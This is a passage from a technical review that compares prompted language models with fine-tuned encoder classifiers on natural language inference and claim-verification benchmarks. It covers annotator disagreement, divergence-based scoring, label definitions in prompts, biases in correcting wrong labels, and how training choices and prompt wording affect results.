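GauntletScore combines two decision models with the large language model in the last row. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, don't name the three models. On the sample, GauntletScore scored 80.0 and the large language model alone scored 79.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The leading systems are also too close to rank, since GauntletScore's 95% interval is about two points wide.

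In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared Jev with the large model GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev scored 73.3 and Astra 73.8. The margin of error on the difference was about five points either way. Astra cost 187 times as much as Jev. Setting Astra to reason more raised its score only to 74.1, though the prompt told it not to write out any reasoning.

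The two systems make different mistakes. Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. Hobbs and Hinson's sample has the same pattern. Their large language model caught 79.5% of the unsupported claims, compared with about 67% for their two decision models, but it accepted only 80% of the supported claims, compared with about 89%. Someone who needs to catch unsupported claims would prefer the large model, despite the tie. They could instead raise the probability required for the decision model to accept a claim, but that would also reject more supported claims.

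Do Rosario and Atef also tried sending Astra only the claims on which Jev was less confident. This scored 74.1 at about a third of Astra's cost, but sending the same share of claims at random scored as well. The combined system still approved 19.2% of the unsupported claims.

Vectara has moved towards using language models to check faithfulness. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues say they chose a language model as judge, with human-labelled examples in its prompt, because of the limits of current detectors, including the company's own small trained model.

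Judging whether a claim is true differs from judging whether a given text supports it. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025), the larger language models did well when they received a fact-checking article about the claim. Without one, all three language models did worse than a fine-tuned RoBERTa, even with material from Google or Wikipedia.

### What predicts which system wins

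The number of labelled pairs is a rough guide to which type of model does better. The encoders lead easily on scientific papers, where they had 229,000 pairs, and are level or slightly behind on finance, where they had 16,200. On NLI4CT, with 1,700 pairs, language models lead. CliniFact is an exception, because BioBERT won there by nearly 27 points although the whole dataset has fewer than 2,000 claims.

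The gap between a field's labels and ordinary usage seems to matter at least as much. In scientific NLI, "entailment" applies whether the second sentence is more general than the first, more specific or equivalent, whereas in ordinary NLI the second sentence must follow from the first. Shaik and colleagues' prompt spelled out these definitions, yet adding four examples still raised GPT-4o's score by 12 points. In NLI4CT, a statement can count as contradicted because the report lacks the evidence one would expect, which most NLI datasets would label neutral. CliniFact's labels come from the trials' recorded results, and the labels may be hard to work out from an instruction alone. In LLM-AggreFact, the task is to decide whether a document supports a claim, and a language model with no training on the benchmark does as well as the best specialised checkers.

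All the systems do worse on long premises, but by different amounts. One of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models scored 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on those of 800 words or more. GauntletScore, which checks the parts of a claim separately, fell from 81.0 to 77.4. On the long news articles, the large language model alone scored 75.0, against 63.9 to 67.8 for the six best decision models. This advantage is uncertain, because the set has only 57 unsupported claims. The best single checker on these articles before GauntletScore was an encoder, FactCG-DeBERTa-L, at 70.1, so a small model can still be a reasonable choice for long premises.

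Among language models not fine-tuned for claim checking, larger ones score much higher. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested several on claims from LLM-AggreFact. Averaged over the 11 datasets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.2, Llama 3.3 70B 76.2 and Llama 3.1 405B 82.7. GPT-4o scored 83.7, and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 87.0. These scores run higher than the leaderboard's, so they are useful only for comparing the models in this paper.

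Fine-tuning can make up for a model's smaller size. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights, scored 76.0 on NLI4CT after fine-tuning on the dataset's small training set, while Phi-4, which is twice as large, scored 73.3 with no examples.

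## Settling what the labels mean

A classifier trained on MNLI has seen 392,702 examples of where annotators drew the line between entailment, neutral and contradiction, while a prompted language model is usually given only the names of the three labels. For example, in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) prompted 32 recent models with the premise, the hypothesis, a question about how they relate and the label names, but no definitions.

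The ordinary meanings of the label names don't settle close cases, so the correct label depends on the dataset's own convention, most of which nobody wrote down. A language model can therefore lose points on pairs it interprets sensibly, while a fine-tuned classifier gains points for knowing the habits of one group of annotators.

### What the instructions asked for

For entailment, SNLI's workers had to write a caption that was "definitely a true description of the photo", using only the original caption and what they knew about the world. Williams and colleagues kept almost the same wording for MNLI, asking for one sentence that was "definitely correct about the situation or event in the line", one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

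SNLI reserves entailment for hypotheses that are definitely true and contradiction for those that are definitely false, so neutral covers everything from the barely possible to the nearly certain. For entailment, RTE requires only that a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. The same pair can therefore be entailment under RTE's rule and neutral under SNLI's.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items. The labels show how people split on pairs like these. Annotators chose between "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither. If they felt uncertain, they were told to "just choose the best category you believe the statement should be in".

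### Pairs that the instructions don't settle

Some hypotheses are likely but not certain to be true given the premise. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators chose neutral. RTE's rule favours entailment here, while requiring the hypothesis to be "definitely" true favours neutral.

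The labels of other pairs depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a boat sinks in the Pacific in one sentence and in the Atlantic in the other. The label is contradiction if both sentences are about one sinking, but neutral if they may be about two boats. Likewise, "Maria stayed in bed until noon" contradicts "Maria took the 8:15 train to work this morning" only if both are about the same day. SNLI mostly avoids this problem because both sentences in a pair describe the same photo.

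Background knowledge causes a third kind of disagreement. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people judge whether a dog playing with a football "is happy". Two chose entailment, reasoning that a playing dog is most likely happy, and three chose neutral because it is hard to say whether a dog is happy. In another pair, the premise describes two large black dogs snarling at each other, and in the hypothesis they are pitbulls. Two people chose neutral, two entailment and one contradiction.

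### Two answers that counted as errors

Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI predictions of Llama 3.1 405B by hand, concentrating on its errors, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one item, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." MNLI's label is contradiction, and 69 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators agreed. The other 31 chose neutral, as did the model. The hypothesis contradicts the premise if the speaker mentions the Cubans' dislike as a reason against annexation, but if the speaker is only predicting their reaction, the premise leaves open what the speaker thinks of the idea.

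In the next item, unlike the Cuba one, the model's answer matched the majority of annotators, but it was still marked wrong. The premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best." The model answered entailment, as did 66 of the 100 annotators, while 32 chose neutral and 2 contradiction. MNLI's label is neutral. "Better" and "best" are equivalent if there were only two campaigns to choose from, but the premise leaves open whether there were others.

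A small number of annotators can easily produce a label like this by luck. Suppose that 32% of people would call the Liddy item neutral and that five of them label it at random. The probability that at least three say neutral is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.32)^j(0.68)^{5-j} \approx 0.19$$

So about one in five groups of five people would give the item MNLI's label. Chance is a less likely explanation for the headphones item. If 7% of people choose entailment, three or more out of five would do so only about three times in a thousand. SNLI's annotators may have used a different standard for entailment than ChaosNLI's, although a pool of 10,000 items should also contain a few labels like this by chance.

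Doubtful labels can also raise a model's score. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is", the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. Llama answered contradiction, which matches MNLI's label, so the answer counted as correct. Only 40 of the 100 annotators chose contradiction, while 48 chose entailment.

### A hundred labels per item

Most datasets have only three to five labels per item, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), so ChaosNLI, with 100, is one of the few that can be used to study disagreement among annotators. To exclude careless annotators but keep those who honestly disagreed, ChaosNLI used control items on which more than 95% of 50 people had given the same label. New annotators had to get five of these right, and about 40% failed. The rest had to stay above 75% accuracy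 on further control items, some hidden among the real ones. Annotators who missed a control item saw the expected answer, so the 100 labels come from people with some shared training.

The new majority label differed from the original one for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. Madaan and colleagues scored their six models against both sets of labels, as Nie and colleagues had done for encoders trained on SNLI and MNLI together. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

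| System | MNLI items, original label | MNLI items, new majority | SNLI items, original label | SNLI items, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 67.4 | 63.5 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| XLNet-large (encoder) | 67.4 | 61.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 67.8 |
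| Majority of 100 other people, 200-item sample | 66 | 86 | 77.5 | 94 |

On the MNLI items, the new labels reverse the ranking. RoBERTa-large is 3.4 points ahead of Llama 3.1 405B on the original labels and 6.1 points behind it on the new ones. This would be expected if the classifier had learned the original annotators' habits. But on the SNLI items, RoBERTa-large gains almost four points from the new labels and stays more than ten points ahead of Llama, so those habits can't fully explain the results. The scores also come from two separate studies, and the Llama models are base models with no instruction training.

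Newer language models do better. Li and colleagues took samples of 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. A vote of the five most accurate of their 32 models matched the new majority on 73.3% of the MNLI items and 86.9% of the SNLI items. These scores are eight to ten points above RoBERTa-large's, though choosing the five models on the same items inflates them a little. They are still below the 86% and 94% that a second group of 100 people reached.

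These figures don't apply to all of MNLI or SNLI, because Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up 5.1% of the full MNLI development set and 3.8% of the full SNLI development set. The remaining items probably have few wrong majority labels. In a pilot on 100 SNLI items with unanimous original labels, 50 new annotators per item disagreed much less.

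Even 5% is large compared with the gaps between the best systems. A system that always gave the new majority label would score at most about 95% on MNLI's original labels, and the best recorded classifier score is 92.2%. OLMo 3 32B and DeBERTaV3-base are 1.3 points apart, so a small difference in how well each matches doubtful labels could decide which scores higher.

### The 2026 check on neutral items

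Riedler and colleagues re-annotated 225 SNLI items whose original label was neutral, with five annotators per item. They defined entailment as "definitely true given the premise". Most items stayed neutral, but 31 moved to entailment. All five annotators agreed on 105 items, and four of the five agreed on another 68.

The share that moved, about 14%, may be higher than among neutral items in general, because this wasn't a random sample of them either. Riedler and colleagues were studying what happens when people see the original photo instead of the caption, so they chose equal numbers of items that earlier annotators had labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction after seeing the photo. Most of the 21 annotators were also not native English speakers, though they rated their English highly.

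Annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed. On a six-point scale, their average confidence was 4.7 on items that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items. More careful annotators won't eliminate this kind of human label variation, so a single correct answer is a poor standard for such items.

### Scoring a model against the spread of answers

A model can instead be scored on how closely its probabilities match the shares of people who chose each label. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $p_k$ be the share of people who chose label $k$, $q_k$ the model's probability for it, and $m_k$ the average of the two:

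$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k + q_k}{2}$$

Terms with $p_k$ or $q_k$ equal to zero count as zero. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. To show what this measure adds to accuracy, the example below compares three invented models on the Cuba item, which has 31% neutral and 69% contradiction.

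| Model | Probability of neutral | Probability of contradiction | Scored on the MNLI label | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | 0.176 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | right | 0.006 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | wrong | 0.043 |

A and B are equally accurate, and both are more accurate than C. But A's divergence from the human answers is about four times C's, because A gives no weight to a reading that nearly a third of people chose.

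Figures from different papers are hard to compare. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses the formula above, while Nie and colleagues take its square root and call it a distance. This makes small values look larger, so Model B's 0.006 becomes 0.08.

On the square-root version, two separate groups of 100 people were 0.06 apart on the SNLI items and 0.07 apart on the MNLI items. The encoders of 2020 were 0.22 to 0.24 away from people on SNLI and 0.31 to 0.32 away on MNLI. A dummy system that gave each label a probability of one third was 0.30 away on MNLI, closer than any of the encoders. The encoders' training partly explains this, because each training pair had one label and the loss was lowest when the classifier put all its probability on that label.

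Madaan and colleagues found that all six of their language models did better than the dummy baseline on MNLI, and that larger models came closer to people than smaller ones did. The models were still much further from people than the two groups of people were from each other.

Letting a model reason first helps a little. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI before and after they wrote out their reasoning. The divergence fell for six of the seven on both MNLI and SNLI items. Accuracy rose for all seven on SNLI but fell for five of them on MNLI. The paper also had one model answer from another's written reasoning. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the answering model accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence. The written reasoning largely determines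 which label comes first but has much less effect on how the model divides the rest of its probability.

Many commercial models return a label and no probabilities. Li and colleagues got round this by treating the 32 models as a panel and using the share of models that chose each label. They then asked how many randomly chosen people would match human opinion equally well. If $h_k$ is the share of all annotators who chose label $k$, the labels of $n$ random people miss the full distribution by an average squared error of

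$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \sum_k h_k^2\right)$$

Averaged over the MNLI items, this error is about 0.45 for one person, 0.23 for two and 0.15 for three. The panel's error was 0.20, so its 32 models together were about as accurate as 2.3 people. On the SNLI items they were as accurate as 3.75 people. Adding more models would raise these figures only to a projected 2.4 and 4.0 at most, because the models tend to err in the same direction on the same items.

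A model's probabilities don't obviously need to match the human shares. A probability of 0.69 could express the model's confidence in its own reading rather than the share of people who would agree. A developer who needs one decision per pair can reasonably care only about the top label. Divergence is more useful for checking whether a system treats contested items as contested, for example when it has to pass doubtful cases to a person.

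### Putting the definitions in the prompt

The obvious way to remove the classifier's advantage is to write the labeling convention into the prompt. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) tested this on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. It measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

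| Model | No definitions | Fixed definitions | Definitions the model wrote from similar training pairs | Fixed definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion weights | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Every kind of definition lowered every model's score. The fixed definitions could hardly have helped, because they were circular (entailment applied "if the premise entails the hypothesis") and gave no guidance on the headphones or the boats. They didn't describe SNLI's convention, so they couldn't test whether language models can learn it from a description.

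The altered definitions are more informative. One version defined entailment as the hypothesis being possibly true, instead of necessarily true. A model that followed this definition would have labeled many neutral pairs as entailment. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both definitions, so it seems to have relied on its own notion of the label. When the definitions were plainly wrong, GPT-4 declined to answer and Llama's score fell to 0.08.

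Mohammadi and colleagues also swapped the definitions among the three labels in all five possible wrong ways. GPT-4's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 and Mistral's from 0.51 to 0.48. These drops are far too small to support their interpretation that models generally put the supplied definitions first. The scores appear to measure agreement with the original labels. If so, a model that fully obeyed the swapped definitions would average about −0.2 on balanced data, because it would get every item wrong under two of the swaps and two-thirds wrong under the other three.

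Definitions helped more where the labels were less familiar. On posts about mental health, GPT-4's score rose from 0.41 to 0.46 with expert definitions and to 0.55 with definitions it had written from similar examples. All four models are now old, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Pennsylvania State University ran a stricter version of the swap on political texts. They moved every definition to a different label, so that "rally" might carry the definition of a march, and counted how often the model followed the new definition and how often it kept the label's original meaning. On three datasets, Mistral 7B followed the new definition on 3% to 13% of the texts and kept the original meaning on 21% to 56%. Most of its other answers matched neither, which suggests that the swap often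 disrupted the model's answers without getting it to use the new definitions.

When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the original labels, both models' agreement with the original meaning rose by 5 to 29 points on all three datasets. Agreement with the new definitions rose reliably in only one of the six cases, by two points. So if the convention changes, a fine-tuned language model needs new labels, much like a fine-tuned classifier, which can't read a definition at all.

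Labelled examples in the prompt had more effect than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues changed only the labels on the examples, the models' answers moved towards the changed labels. The models followed the new meaning much more often when the examples and the new definitions agreed. This fits the scientific NLI results, where examples helped GPT-4o even though the prompt already defined the labels. On e-SNLI, though, adding examples to the definitions lowered GPT-4's score from 0.80 to 0.70.

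Swapping whole definitions is an artificial test, and political categories differ from NLI labels. Mishra and colleagues note that the test doesn't show whether a model would accept a slightly different boundary for a label it already knows, which is what an NLI prompt usually needs. The most promising prompt for that purpose would contain a rule for each kind of hard case and a few labelled pairs that illustrate the rule. Those pairs count towards the language model's label budget.

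### Finding wrong labels

A label that most people reject may be a mistake, or it may be a minority reading that someone can defend. VariErr, a set of 500 MNLI items that also appear in ChaosNLI, uses two rounds of annotation to mark individual labels as errors or as genuine variation (*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, 2026). Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who built it in 2024, had annotators explain their labels and then judge whether each explanation supported the label. Of the automatic ways they tested to find the errors, GPT-4 did best, ahead of methods designed for the job, but it did worse than people.

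The pairs a model gets wrong are an efficient place to start looking for wrong labels. Stacey and colleagues found that wrong labels were more than ten times as common among SNLI training pairs that a fine-tuned language model had misclassified as among ordinary pairs. But reviewing only the pairs where the model and the label disagree is a biased way to correct a test set.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items and 50 wrong labels. The language model gives the right answer on 30 of the 50 and repeats the wrong label on the other 20. If reviewers check only the items where the model and the label disagree, they correct 30 labels and the model's accuracy rises by 3 points. They miss the other 20, and correcting those would lower its accuracy by 2 points. Correcting all 50 labels would therefore raise accuracy by only 1 point. The partial review overstates the gain by 2 points, which is more than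 the lead of any language model over RoBERTa-base on MNLI.

Using a different language model to find the errors only partly solves this. Li and colleagues also measured how often their 32 models made the same mistakes, and found that, against the majority label, the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. If GPT-6 flags the errors in a comparison between Claude and DeBERTa, the corrections will probably still favour Claude, because it is likely to share many of GPT-6's readings. DeBERTa would lose points wherever a correction replaced a label it had learned to reproduce.

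The corrections are fairer if annotators don't see any system's answer or the original label, and if they also review a random sample of the unflagged items to estimate how many wrong labels the search missed. Re-annotating only the items on which the two systems differ takes less work, and it is fair to both because any of those labels can be corrected in either direction.

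## Training the classifier and prompting the language model

Even after the meaning of the labels is settled, carelessly training the classifier or prompting the language model can change which one scores higher. One classifier scored no better than guessing until the experimenter changed its training schedule. Rewording one sentence of a prompt changed the score of a language model with 7 billion weights by almost nine points.

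### Choosing an encoder

The gap between a weak encoder and a strong one is larger than many of the gaps between classifiers and language models. For MNLI, Dikaios and colleagues list 84.6% for BERT-base and 91.1% for DeBERTa-large. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, GPT-4o-mini scored one point higher than ELECTRA-small on MNLI and eight points lower than RoBERTa-large, so the choice of encoder alone determines which type of system appears better.

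Losing to BERT-base is therefore strong evidence that a language model is worse than fine-tuned classifiers, but beating it shows little. Wang and colleagues used BERT-base as their only classifier in 2023, and it beat zero-shot ChatGPT on nine of ten datasets for NLI and sentence similarity. A better encoder would probably have widened the lead, so the choice of BERT-base doesn't undermine their conclusion. Madaan and colleagues also compared their language models with a fine-tuned BERT, and the larger models did far better than it on ANLI. It is unclear whether those models would also have beaten a DeBERTa trained on ANLI.

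DeBERTaV3 and RoBERTa-large are sensible baselines for English, and mDeBERTa is for other languages. Newer designs can do worse than older ones. In tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, ModernBERT-base did worse than RoBERTa-base on RTE with the same training settings.

### Choosing the training data

The encoder should train on the test's own dataset when the test uses familiar text, and on every other NLI dataset the experimenter can use when it uses unfamiliar text. An encoder trained only on SNLI is a weak baseline in the second case. Stacey and colleagues found that even language models lose accuracy on other datasets after fine-tuning on SNLI alone.

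The examples in the language model's prompt should come from the same sources as the classifier's training data. *MERGE* (2025), which tests models on SNLI and MNLI pairs with some words replaced, does something similar. Its encoders were trained on SNLI, MNLI or a combination of NLI datasets. Its language models saw SNLI examples before SNLI items, MNLI examples before MNLI items, or three examples from each dataset. A handful of examples still carries far less information than several hundred thousand training pairs.

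### Tuning, and a baseline that failed

The main settings are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes over the data, the batch size and the maximum input length. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, three passes and batches of 32 for all their encoders. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with the same passes and batch size, and cut inputs at 128 word pieces. That limit is long enough for photo captions but would remove most of a long clinical trial report.

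A fair baseline needs at least a small search over learning rates, with the choice made on held-out pairs. On MNLI, these pairs have to come from the training data, because most published scores are for the matched development set, which therefore serves as the test set. Setting aside 5,000 of the 392,702 training pairs barely reduces the classifier's accuracy.

*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* reports a RoBERTa-large training run that failed. The training set combined SNLI with copies of about half its pairs, altered with slang, emoji or filler words, for a total of 825,000 pairs. The loss stayed near 2.2 for all 77,000 training steps, and the finished model scored 33.82%, about what it would get by giving every pair the same label.

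A learning-rate warm-up fixed the problem. Training started with a very small learning rate, which increased gradually over the first 6% of training, or about 4,600 steps. With the warm-up, the loss fell from 2.2 to 0.30, and the model scored 92.94% on the original SNLI pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 66.65% on the same pairs, which is 33 points above the failed classifier but 26 points below the repaired one.

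RoBERTa-large trained normally without a warm-up on unaltered pairs, and ELECTRA-small trained normally on the altered ones. The paper attributes the collapse to the combination of a large model, a larger training set and unfamiliar text from the first batch onwards. That is plausible, but an unlucky random start could also explain a single collapsed run.

A classifier that gives every example the same label is harder to spot on a two-label task than on a three-label one, where few people would publish a score of 33.8%. In an earlier study, Talman, Chatzikyriakidis and others reported 47.3% for a RoBERTa-base classifier trained on RTE pairs without their nouns. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment in 2026, they got 62.9%. They noticed that 131 of the 277 development pairs, or 47.3%, are entailments, so the original classifier had probably labelled every pair an entailment.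 Counting how often a classifier gives each label takes a minute and would have revealed the problem.

### Several seeds

The random seed sets the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training pairs, so two runs that differ only in their seed give different scores. The differences are usually small on a large dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, for example, reproduced their earlier MNLI scores for RoBERTa-base and BERT-base to within 0.6 points. Scores on small datasets such as RTE are less predictable.

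Even a small spread in scores matters when two encoders perform similarly. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) reports scores on six measures for two ModernBERT models that differ only in their pre-training text. The models' scores differ by 0.1 to 0.6 points, while the spreads around the individual scores range from 0.09 to 0.67 points, so a single run of each model could easily rank them in the wrong order.

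A reasonable minimum is to run three to five seeds and report the average and spread. Computing time is rarely a good reason to run only one seed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's fine-tuning, scoring of open models and contamination checks took about 59 hours in total on a graphics processor.

### Writing the instruction

To test a language model, the experimenter first writes an instruction that states the question, gives the two texts and lists the permitted labels. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, measured how much one sentence of that instruction affects accuracy. They gave three small models the same SNLI pairs four times, changing only the sentence describing what to look for and keeping the label list, its one-line definitions and the output format fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with margins of error of about three to five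 points.

| What the sentence asked the model to look for | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three relations | 47.6 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Enough support to make the hypothesis true | 37.8 | 83.0 | 61.4 |
| Information that makes the hypothesis false | 45.8 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Whether the premise leaves the hypothesis open | 42.2 | 75.4 | 52.0 |
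| Share of items whose label changed at least once | 57.0 | 24.4 | 35.0 |

Mistral's scores varied by 19 points. It found only 19% of the contradictions with the first wording, 45% with the third and 1% with the fourth. Qwen's scores varied less, but with the fourth wording it found 54% of the contradictions, down from 81%, while finding nearly all the neutral pairs.

Kim and colleagues deliberately slanted three of the wordings, so ordinary rewording should usually matter less. Dikaios and colleagues saw only small effects from minor changes in phrasing. The best wording also depends on the model. Asking about contradictions helped Mistral, which had been missing them, but made no clear difference to Qwen.

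The accuracy of larger models also varies with the prompt. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, wrote 4,304 problems about comparisons. A typical one asks whether "Taro is heavier than Hanako" entails "Taro is heavy", which it doesn't. They translated nine prompts from a public collection of English templates. Some ask whether one can conclude the hypothesis, others whether it follows or whether it is true, and one puts the hypothesis before the premise. Every model's accuracy varied with the prompt, especially that of an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion weights and a base model with 70 billion.

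The order of premise and hypothesis in the prompt can also matter. In *When LLMs Annotate*, Panahi and Kelleher (2026) tested six models on Farsi NLI with eight prompt versions and found that this order significantly affected how stable the answers were.

There is less evidence on whether the order of the labels matters. All nine Japanese prompts list the labels in one order, and so do Kim and colleagues' four. An experimenter can test this by running the prompt on development pairs with the list rotated, so that each label comes first once.

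In older tests, Wang and colleagues tried a common addition to prompts, telling ChatGPT that it was a biomedical or clinical expert. Its accuracy on sentence similarity in those fields stayed the same or fell.

### Adding labelled examples

Examples can go into the prompt as plain text or as an imitation of an earlier chat. The ANLI prompts in *The ROI of Small Examples* use the chat form. For each example, a user message contains the premise and hypothesis, and an assistant reply contains only the label, on a line that begins with "LABEL:". The test item follows as the last message, which encourages the model to answer in the same format.

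The order of the parts of a prompt can also matter. When Wang and colleagues put the task description and the annotation guidelines before the examples in a sentence-similarity prompt, 441 of the first 500 replies were unusable. When they put the task description after the examples, the model returned scores.

In Madaan and colleagues' tests, most of the gain from examples came from the first one, with little further gain after the third or fourth. They drew the examples at random once and kept them fixed, so the results partly depend on which examples were drawn. The models also had to answer with an option letter, and the first example may mainly have shown them how to answer in that format.

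Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer base models that answered with the label word, and got a different result. The table gives OLMo 3 32B's centred accuracy, which corrects for a constant preference for one label.

| Examples in the prompt | MNLI | RTE | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 91.3 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Five | 89.0 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 64.4 | 60.8 |
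| Five, with all nouns deleted | 89.2 | 91.7 | 75.1 | 62.8 | 60.8 |

Five examples in the prompt added one to four points on ANLI and nothing on MNLI, where the model was already strong. Examples with the nouns removed worked almost as well, although they are nearly unreadable. The model can't have learned much about inference from them, so it probably picked up the answer format or the mix of labels.

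The label of a single example in the prompt can also affect a model's answers. Dikaios and colleagues prompted five small models with a single entailment, neutral or contradiction example. On MNLI, the entailment example gave the best results for three of the five. Mistral showed no reliable effect.

To see how an example changes the mix of answers, they compared the share of items given each label, $p_k$, with the true share, $q_k$:

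$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

This distance is 0 when the model uses each label as often as it should. On a balanced three-label test, its maximum is 0.667, which the model reaches by giving the same answer every time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.141 with no examples, 0.007 with an entailment example and 0.296 with a neutral one. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, a neutral example raised the distance from 0.260 to 0.607, close to the maximum. Using the labels in the right proportions doesn't guarantee that individual predictions are correct. With the entailment example, Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 was only 0.686.

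Mikami and colleagues tested the same effect more directly. When the prompt contained an example with the same template and label as the test problem, all three models they tried did better than with no example. When the example was closely related but had a different label, GPT-4o still did slightly better than with no example, but the two open models did worse, especially Swallow 70B, a Llama model with extra Japanese training. Experimenters should therefore use examples that cover all the labels, and repeat the test with several draws of examples.

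### Letting the model reason first

The evidence on whether reasoning in writing before answering helps with NLI is mixed.

The clearest gains from reasoning are on related tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models with reasoning on and off on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam. Reasoning added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Claude's gain came from the logical reasoning questions, where it improved by 3.9 points, while its reading comprehension score changed by only 0.2. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), reasoning helped models understand sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On easy questions about the most complex sentences, Claude gained 13.7 points when the sentence described something plausible and 48.9 points when it described something implausible, where common sense couldn't help it guess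 the answer.

These results suggest that reasoning should help most on pairs that take several steps to judge, such as many in ANLI, and least on pairs that an ordinary reader judges immediately. Grok 4.7, which always reasons, fits this pattern because it scores high on ANLI and low on MNLI, but it is only one model.

Reasoning may also lead a model away from the ordinary reading that most NLI labels record. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), reasoning makes models read "some" and "or" literally. Most people take "Some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did. On a literal reading, the sentence is also true if everyone left, so a model that adopts this reading would answer "neutral" where many annotators chose "entailment".

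Few studies directly test whether reasoning helps on NLI. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised accuracy on ChaosNLI's SNLI items but lowered it for most models on its MNLI items. The older evidence against reasoning is weak. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo with written reasoning scored well below a DeBERTaV3 baseline, but this doesn't show what the model would have scored without reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned without examples, but the task was sentence similarity, and the model reasoned by adding up scores for features such as shared words and sentence structure.

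The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on whether the model can still reason when asked for a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. Their most accurate model scored 2.7 points higher with reasoning than when asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer immediately. The smaller figure is more relevant to a developer who would ask only for a label, while the larger one better isolates the effect of written reasoning.

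Ariel and colleagues also report that users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models. For those models, the experimenter can only choose a reasoning setting and report it. For the others, it is worth trying reasoning both on and off on development pairs and reporting the extra cost of reasoning per item.

### Reading off the answer

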